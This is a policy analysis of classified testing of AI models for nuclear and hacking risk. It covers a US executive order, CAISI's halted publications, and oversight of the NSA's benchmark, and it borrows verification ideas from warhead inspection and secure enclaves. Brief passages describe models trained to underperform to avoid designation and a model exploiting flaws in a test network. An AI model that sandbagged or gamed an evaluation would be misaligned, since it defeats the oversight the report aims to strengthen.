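The arguments against sharing are much weaker for verdicts and the conditions of a test. Neither would help South Korea build a bomb or give a spy anything worth copying. The AI Office could use them, for example, to ask a company to withdraw a claim, delay a version with fewer safeguards or put more money into its own tests. Washington's remaining worry would be a leak, because news that a particular model gives useful nuclear help would attract people to that model. The Commission would have to explain any restriction to the company, and possibly to a court, so it could not promise to keep an unfavourable verdict secret for long.

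## The United States extends classified testing to cyber risk

Allies have depended on the United States much less to judge cyber risk, the danger that a model helps people break into computers. UK AISI publishes its own hacking tests, AI companies report theirs, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish assessments that anyone could compare with those tests. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. At about the same time, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

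### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* links the expansion to how quickly models are getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

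The agreements let CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examine a model before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the details. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. It is unclear whether the NNSA had such versions of Claude.

By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST does not say how many concerned hacking or how many took place in a classified setting. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", so the companies have accepted such tests, but the tests may not have happened yet.

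Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. They also give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce that CAISI convenes. This arrangement suits a small civilian unit because CAISI knows how to test models and other agencies know which systems an attacker would target. NIST's announcement does not list the agencies in TRAINS or mention nuclear risk.

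CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI published assessments voluntarily, so officials could stop publishing them without changing a law or breaking a contract.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is mostly about defending computers from attack. Section 3, which covers the testing of AI models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. The Pentagon acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

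The agencies must begin with a "classified benchmarking process" that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA then sets a threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cybersecurity), the President's science adviser and others. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order gives no other definition of the term. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI.

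The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide who learns what. A developer might receive a full account of its model's attacks, or only "high-level metrics and guidance" like those Anthropic gets from the NNSA. Employees without clearances may not be allowed to read a detailed result even if their company receives one.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and the order's stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. The order sets no separate review period before public release.

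The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. De Mooy (2026) suspects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies cooperate anyway because they expect to be worse off if they resist. They had some reason to expect this, because ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

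The order's test for a covered frontier model concerns only cyber capability. A model that gave excellent advice on nuclear weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order doesn't limit what the government may examine once it has access to a covered model, so the NNSA could perhaps ask to examine one during the 30 days. But Section 3 does not name the Department of Energy among its agencies.

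The order does not mention allies, and it describes American policy as an "America First cybersecurity effort". An allied government might qualify as a trusted partner, since the order doesn't define the term, but the order doesn't entitle it to early access or to the results. In September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had examined them. That request followed the same sequence as the order, in which the US government gets access first and selected partners get it afterwards.

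### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported in the week after the order that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models internally. Hindustan Times carries the story under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

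The newspaper attributes this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. No written version of the instruction appears to be public.

The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing is stronger. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit no longer published its research and that in August members of Congress had started asking why. The Associated Press doesn't say who was responsible, so the evidence for Cairncross's role still comes from the unnamed sources in the first report. Later commentators who mention the instruction seem to rely on the same press coverage.

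The reason for the halt is also uncertain. It was apparently meant to last only while agencies worked out the new process. But some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were trying to gain more control over model testing, and complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. There had been friction before. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, and it later told the unit to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Hindustan Times story mentions no case in which a CAISI assessment revealed something dangerous. That doesn't prove there was none, but it makes a dispute over authority at least as plausible an explanation as a leak.

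### From June to November

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum, which had paired classified cyber tests by the NSA with unclassified ones by CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service, under the new memorandum the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center are to help companies protect their technology, which could include joint testing. The Hindustan Times reports that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. Nothing in the published memorandum indicates that CAISI will resume its public role.

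The White House met the order's August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

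It is almost as hard to find out which companies take part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director confirmed the agency's interest in testing every company's models but did not say which companies were taking part. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Customers can't tell from his statement whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model or asked for any changes. Anthropic's customers know similarly little about the NNSA's tests of Claude.

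CAISI lost its second director of the year in July, when Chris Fall resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will lead the unit to soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring it more influence and money.

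NIST opened a new testing platform in July, but it doesn't replace CAISI's reports. Another NIST division runs it, and the first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside specialists submit their own data and questions, NIST runs leading models on them, and the specialists receive the scores. NIST keeps the data hidden so that developers can't train models on them. The platform is a useful precedent for cyber testing because it protects the questions without classifying them.

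On November 24 the unit resumed publishing with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 22 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The draft covers how to run a test and contains no results for particular models. CAISSI does not appear to have published a new model assessment since June. Nuclear testers may still benefit from the guidance, because they also need to measure uplift and can discuss the method without discussing weapons.

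### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that atomic scientists founded in 1945, objects to how much authority the order gives one official. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

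The director will probably have the final say on individual models, although the order's wording is less definite. The sentence that gives the director the decision directly follows a clause about determining the threshold, so it could be read as covering only the threshold and leaving open who applies that threshold to each model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also reads the order as giving the director the final say on individual models. The framework, which is secret, may settle the question.

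A classified test could misclassify a model by chance, and the mistake could go unnoticed. Consider a hypothetical test with 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60 successes. A model that would succeed at 55% of such tasks in the long run should fall below the threshold. But the number of successes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5 tasks, so the model has roughly an 18% chance of solving 60 or more and being designated a covered frontier model. A model with a true rate of 65% has about a 12% chance of not being designated. An assessor who could see the score and run 400 fresh tasks would find most of these errors. A company told only "covered" or "not covered" can't tell whether the result was close.

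Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, as outside assessors. Her candidates are a national security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, a communications and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that the extra step would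 take time and money, but considers both manageable.

The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but much less independent of the Pentagon, which sponsors these centres and includes the NSA. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies in charge of the test as an advantage, but those relationships also give a centre a reason to hesitate before telling a major customer that its threshold is wrong. Having the centres report to Congress as well would help. Nuclear testing is a further reason for caution. Los Alamos and Livermore are also federally funded research centres, and their expertise makes the NNSA's judgments more credible but hasn't made them more public.

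Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations have early access to new models, and there is no public rule for how they were chosen. An allied government could use published criteria to check whether it is eligible.

### What a cyber test has to keep secret

The administration has published little argument for secrecy. The clearest short statement of the case comes from Hickok, who opposes the order but notes that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the US government can and cannot detect. This is a strong argument, because publishing the tasks could reveal weaknesses in real military networks, software flaws that the maker has not fixed, or what intelligence agencies know about a foreign government's hacking tools. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to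 do well on them, or to do badly to avoid the designation.

None of this requires the government to hide a review's existence, length or outcome. De Mooy compares the test with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. The government has long published the thresholds for those controls while keeping its assessment methods classified, so companies could look up the permitted key length or processing speed and see whether their products were within the limit. She wants published thresholds for AI too, along with yearly statistics on reviews and a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction.

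The comparison is imperfect because a chip maker knows its chip's speed, whereas an AI company doesn't know how well its model can hack until someone tests it. Earlier rules relied on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to know beforehand, but De Mooy concedes that it is a poor guide to danger. A little extra training can change a model's abilities without bringing the total computing power near the limit. A public threshold for hacking would therefore need a public test, and the NSA could keep a harder, classified test for models that passed.

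Such a public test is feasible because testers don't need a classified answer key to check whether a model can hack, as they do for weapon design. They can build a network of computers, tell the model to break in and see whether it succeeds. Secrecy law is also more flexible for hacking, because most cyber secrets are ordinary national security information, and a flaw that a model discovers in commercial software isn't "born secret". The table compares the two fields on the five parts of a test.

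| Part of the test | Nuclear weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Selection alone can make them secret | Outsiders can write their own; those based on real government networks or unfixed flaws need protection |
| Reference answers | Restricted Data for the most important questions | Usually none needed, because the attack works or fails |
| Graders | Cleared weapons scientists | Software for most tasks, with experts to read the records |
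| Model output | Possibly secret as soon as the model writes it | Rarely secret, but dangerous until users install a fix |
| Verdict | The NNSA and Anthropic withhold it | Companies and UK AISI publish theirs; the NSA need not |

Outsiders still have to do more than count successful attacks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers who look only at the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, a model might break into the test network through an error in how the testers built it, which would be weak evidence that it could break into other networks. Other researchers can catch this if the testers publish the full record of what the model did. Testers can usually publish the record for an invented network, once they have removed from it any flaw that also exists in real software.

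A security flaw loses most of its value to attackers once the maker releases a fix and users install it, so a tester can often publish the details a few months later. The case for permanent secrecy is therefore much weaker in cyber testing than for weapon design, where a correct answer keeps its value. A description of how the NSA detects intruders, however, might stay sensitive for a long time.

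Outsiders can't measure how well a model would attack a classified military network, or whether it can find a flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about. Simulated networks also tend to be easier targets than real ones, which have defenders watching for intruders. The NSA can make its tests more realistic, which is the best reason to have a classified test in addition to the public ones. But the more of this material the government keeps in one place, the more attractive that place becomes to spies. The Congressional Research Service warns of this risk for federal systems that hold threat data and details of companies' models.

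Hickok expects that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. They have reason to be wary, because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and it may not want to tell an ally about every flaw that a model can find. Allies therefore have a particular reason to want their own tests, which they can run if they have access to the model. If British testers and the NSA disagreed about whether a model could break into a well-defended network, the British could build such a network and run the model against it in front of witnesses. AWE can't settle a disagreement with the NNSA over a weapon design in a comparable way.

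## Checking a result without seeing the secrets: lessons from warhead inspection

If the NNSA and AWE disagree about a weapon design, neither can prove to witnesses that it is right without revealing the secret to them. Arms control experts know this problem well, because a country that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince foreign inspectors that it has done so without revealing how the warhead works. In 2007 Britain and Norway began practising such inspections in a project known as the UK-Norway Initiative, the first attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them to work on this problem together.

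### The UK-Norway Initiative

In the main exercise, in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, an invented nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played Luvania, an invented country without nuclear weapons that came to inspect the work. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) explain in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* that the swap reduced the risk of revealing British secrets and let each side see the problem from the other's position. The "bomb" contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material common in hospitals and industry, instead of plutonium.

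The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes. The inspectors marked the seals on containers and doors with glitter set in glue. The glitter's random pattern is very hard to copy, so the inspectors could compare photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

To check what was in a closed container, the two sides built an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed, non-secret answer. Before the inspection, they agree on what it should look for. A detector next to the container then records the energies of the gamma rays coming out. With a real warhead, this record would be secret. A computer in a closed unit compares the record with the agreed description and turns on a green light if the declared material is there, or a red light if there is none or too little. The unit then deletes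 the record.

With such a device, the host must be sure that nothing secret leaks, and the inspector must be sure that the answer is true. Meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. An inspector who suspects that the green light comes on regardless of what is in the container would like to take the device apart after a measurement, but the host can't allow that because the device has just held secret data. Britain and Norway therefore designed the device together and built it from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any part for a spare, then examine the original part.

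The inspectors used the device four times, and it confirmed the declared material each time. Both teams ended the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations. They also found that the inspectors could follow an object through the building and show that nobody had swapped it, but couldn't prove that it had been a Torland bomb in the first place. Experts call this the "initialization problem", and the exercise did not solve it.

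A second exercise, held at AWE in December 2010 with the British as hosts and the Norwegians as inspectors, went worse. The hosts had instructions to put security first and only to react to requests. They would not hand over building plans or discuss how the containers were made, and their vague language led to misunderstandings. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable plan for using the detector. Nobody had cheated, but a host that follows its secrecy rules exactly can still give inspectors almost nothing to rely on. The NNSA could easily do the same to anyone who asks about its tests.

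More access to secrets does not fully solve this. Britain and the United States also practised inspections together, and the US Department of Energy (2017) says their 1958 treaty let them examine highly sensitive questions in depth. Yet when they staged a dismantlement in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

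The British and Norwegian engineers then tested their device on real plutonium, at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They used the results to estimate its false-positive and false-negative rates in a laboratory. They were still working out how to interpret a green light when nobody knows the true contents, and they stressed that the device was a research tool.

### The Trilateral Initiative

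The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a similar device from 1996 to 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to check plutonium from dismantled weapons while its shape and composition were still secret. Converting the plutonium to an unclassified form first could have taken decades.

Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), he recounts that the partners considered every possible method of measurement and concluded that each one could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They decided to compare the measurements with non-secret reference values behind an information barrier, so that inspectors would learn only whether a result was above or below the reference value. The device would check whether plutonium was present, what mix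 of isotopes it had, and how much there was. If anyone opened the device, a security system would shut it down.

The inspectors would also get reference samples, some made to pass the checks and some made to fail. They would catch a device that always showed green, because it would show green for the samples made to fail. Testers of AI models could borrow this idea.

The host country had to build the instrument and certify that it leaked no classified information. The IAEA then had to satisfy itself that an instrument built by the country under inspection gave accurate readings. Shea called this the agency's most challenging task, and it was still unresolved when the project ended, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). The paper is an account of a seminar at VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that later studied AI and nuclear security.

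After elections in both countries, the new governments ended the project before anyone could use the method. They decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Scientists carried on and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The partners had also drafted a model agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think governments could still use.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

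An information barrier must briefly hold a secret, which a hidden memory chip could retain. Physicists at Princeton and Yale tried to avoid this risk by never recording the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, compared objects by sending neutrons through them. The host first loads detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. The inspector then sends neutrons through an object in front of the detectors, which adds the object's image to the negative. If the object matches the genuine warhead, the two cancel out and every detector shows the same total, apart from random noise. The inspector could have predicted that total and so learns nothing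 about the design. If the object is different, a pattern appears.

A cheating host could prepare a negative that matches a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, one of which is a fake, and the host has prepared one set of detectors to match it. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of pairing the two, in which case the fake passes. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's total chance of getting away with it is

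1/10 + (9/10 × 10%) = 19%.

Repeating the test with a new random choice would cut this to about 4% (19% of 19%). A failed attempt to cheat would also reveal something about the host's design, which gives the host another reason not to try.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, with no nuclear material. The matching pattern gave a flat result. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube had replaced a steel one, was less certain, because a genuine object would look that odd by chance about 1.3% of the time. The two sides would have to agree beforehand whether to reject an object on that evidence. The method also needs one warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, so the initialization problem remains. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting the inspectors choose one from a weapon in service.

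Experts are fairly hopeful about such methods, though the work is unfinished. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which brings together countries with and without nuclear weapons, concluded that several countries should be able to monitor a dismantlement together, despite tough challenges (IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). A workshop described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) still included training on how to check a warhead without endangering classified information.

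### Hiding the questions from the developer and the model from the tester

In AI testing, the tester usually wants to hide its questions and the developer wants to hide the model's weights. Normally, either the tester exposes its questions by typing them into the developer's system, or the developer hands over the weights.

A secure enclave can act as an information barrier between the developer and the tester. The enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint and approve the code. The developer then sends in the model, the tester sends in the questions, and the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

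OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops software for this purpose, tried it in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds of computing. The trial showed where the delays would be, but OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it didn't reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

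In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons models, data or test questions may have to stay confidential. The announcement describes planned research, reports no trial and does not mention nuclear weapons.

The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on independent checks of AI systems, tested the model with unpublished prompts that no model had processed, some of them about nuclear and radiological hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own prompts. The testers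 couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

The test ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models would need many chips linked together. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilot shows that the method can work but gives no information about what Gemini knows. The paper says the main obstacle is now the time people need for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power.

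The pilot also had Shea's problem: the inspected party supplied the instrument. AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, but the enclave was in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report on what software was running. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. It knew this and accepted the arrangement. That risk is reasonable for a non-profit with a few unpublished prompts, but probably not for a weapons agency whose answer key stays dangerous for decades.

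In any case, the NNSA could not use a commercial cloud this way, because Restricted Data stays classified even when encrypted. An enclave would be more useful inside a government's own secure building. The government's questions would never leave the building, and the enclave would keep the government from copying the weights. That might reassure a company like Mistral if it wanted an NNSA test, or an American company if AWE had asked it for a closed model. The two sides would need a way to check the enclave's software without connecting the enclave to the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would give both sides the same kind of guarantee.

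### Where the comparison with warheads fails

The main difference between inspecting warheads and testing AI models is in the grading. A warhead inspector's device compares a number with a threshold that both sides can agree on in advance. A tester of AI models has to decide whether several paragraphs of advice would help someone build a weapon. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff read and judged the replies themselves. The enclave protected their prompts but gave outsiders no evidence that they had judged well.

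In principle, another AI model could do the grading inside the enclave and release only a verdict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses a similar idea, in which an AI reviews a company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. According to the paper, inspectors would have to verify that the review happens every time, that nobody can trick the reviewer, and that it is good enough at reviewing code. A nuclear grader would also need the classified answers, and weapons scientists would have to check its grades before anyone relied on them.

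Comparing two models might be easier than judging one on its own, as it is with warheads. Graders could read answers from a new model and from an older one they had already judged acceptable, without knowing which was which. The only result reported would be whether the new model was clearly more helpful. This wouldn't work for the first model in the series, because there would be no earlier model to compare it with.

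A green light can also leak information if the tester uses it too often. Norway and the United Kingdom warned that harmless answers to separate requests can become sensitive in combination. One light for a whole nuclear test reveals very little, but a separate light for each question would reveal as much as a score for each question. A developer could submit dozens of slightly different versions of a model and see which change turned the light red, so the tester would have to limit the number of attempts.

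Confirming what was tested is easier for AI models than for warheads. Inspectors can't prove that an object is the declared bomb, but a developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and anyone with access to the weights can use it to check that the tested model is the one the company sells. The fingerprint doesn't cover filters, search tools or later updates, and it can't show whether the testers brought out everything the model could do.

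### How much a "no concern" verdict is worth

Even a completely honest verdict is hard to use without knowing how often the test is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 10% chance of giving serious uplift, and that the test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would clear 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would be 20 ÷ 830, or 2.4%.

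| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of serious uplift after "no concern" | Chance of serious uplift after "concern" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |

The same two words can thus mean a risk of 0.6% or one almost ten times as high, and an outsider who doesn't know the error rates can't tell which. In the worst case, the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, and the risk stays at 10%. Many alarms would also be false, as with the nuclear classifier. The last column shows that even a good test is wrong about half the time when it raises a concern.

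A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If each test catches 80% of dangerous models, only 4 of the 100 dangerous models pass both, along with 729 harmless ones. The chance that a model passing both is dangerous then falls to 0.5%.

A second team adds much less if it uses the first team's questions, as it would with a shared answer key. Suppose that, of the 20 dangerous models the first team missed, 15 passed because no question covered the subject that made them dangerous. The second team would also miss those 15, though it would catch nearly all of the other five. If the teams' false alarms were still independent, the risk after two clear verdicts would be about 2.1%, hardly better than the 2.4% after one.

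The NNSA might not know its own error rates, but it could estimate them with the Trilateral Initiative's method of using reference samples that should pass or fail. In a secure building, its staff could train some models on classified weapons information, leave others without it, and mix both kinds in with the graders' usual models. If the graders caught 16 of 20 models trained on secrets, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 80%, but with so few models the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 56% to 94%. In the example above, that range would put the risk after a clear verdict between about 0.7% and 5%. The estimated detection rate could also be too high, because a model trained on secrets may be easier to catch than one that has inferred them from public sources. The NNSA would have to guard the specially trained models as closely as the secrets in them.

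### Four ways to let outsiders check more

None of these options requires the NNSA to publish a question or an answer. The table's cost and risk ratings are rough judgments.

| Option | Cost | Risk of a leak | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and error rates | Moderate, because the tester must first measure its errors | Low for overall rates, higher for rates by subject | A way to work out how much a verdict is worth |
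| Unclassified summary of each test | Low | Low for one summary, higher as verdicts accumulate | The version, date and conditions of the test, and perhaps the verdict |
| Cleared allied observers | Moderate | Moderate, because more people see secrets | A second government's opinion of how well the tester worked |
| Parallel national tests | High | Low for American secrets if the ally uses only its own knowledge | An independent verdict |

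Summaries are the easiest place to start. The NNSA has already used secret knowledge to write a list of indicators for Anthropic without disclosing that knowledge, and a one-page summary of a test's conditions should be easier to write. The summary would give the public the same facts as a letter to the AI Office, but readers would still have to trust the agency about the result.

Publishing error rates would help the same readers more, since anyone could repeat the calculation above. The NNSA should probably publish only the overall rate and the number of models it is based on. That would reveal almost nothing about weapons, whereas a rate for each subject could show a would-be weapon maker where the graders are weakest. Cleared reviewers would have to confirm the figures. One proposal would use research centres to check the NSA's cyber tests, and those centres could also confirm these figures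 without giving any foreigner access.

Allied observers could check things that no document can show, such as whether graders knew which models were the reference samples. The 1958 treaty would make British observers the easiest to admit, but originator control would limit what they could tell anyone else.

An uncleared observer could also be useful, as the UK-Norway exercises showed. A Norwegian or Canadian official could check the model's fingerprint on its way into the secure building, watch staff seal the computer, and confirm that the verdict came from that computer on that day. The observer would not need to see the questions or answers. The exercise at AWE suggests that this works only if the two sides agree on detailed procedures beforehand. If the hosts decide on the day what to allow, they are likely to refuse anything they haven't thought about.

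Parallel tests cost the most because each country needs its own weapons scientists, questions and secure computers, and access to the model. They are the only option that could bring the risk in the example down to 0.5%, if neither team copies the other. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking warheads that uses cryptographic commitments. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides its contents until it is opened, and its owner can't change them unnoticed. AWE and the NNSA could exchange commitments to their verdicts before opening either, and AWE could later show that it hadn't repeated the American answer.

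The two verdicts might disagree. In the example, one "concern" and one "no concern" from equally good tests raise the chance of serious uplift from 10% to about 16%. That is too low to prove that the model is dangerous, but high enough that the two governments would have to find out why their graders disagreed. If they couldn't show each other their answer keys, they could still compare the test conditions and run both tests again.
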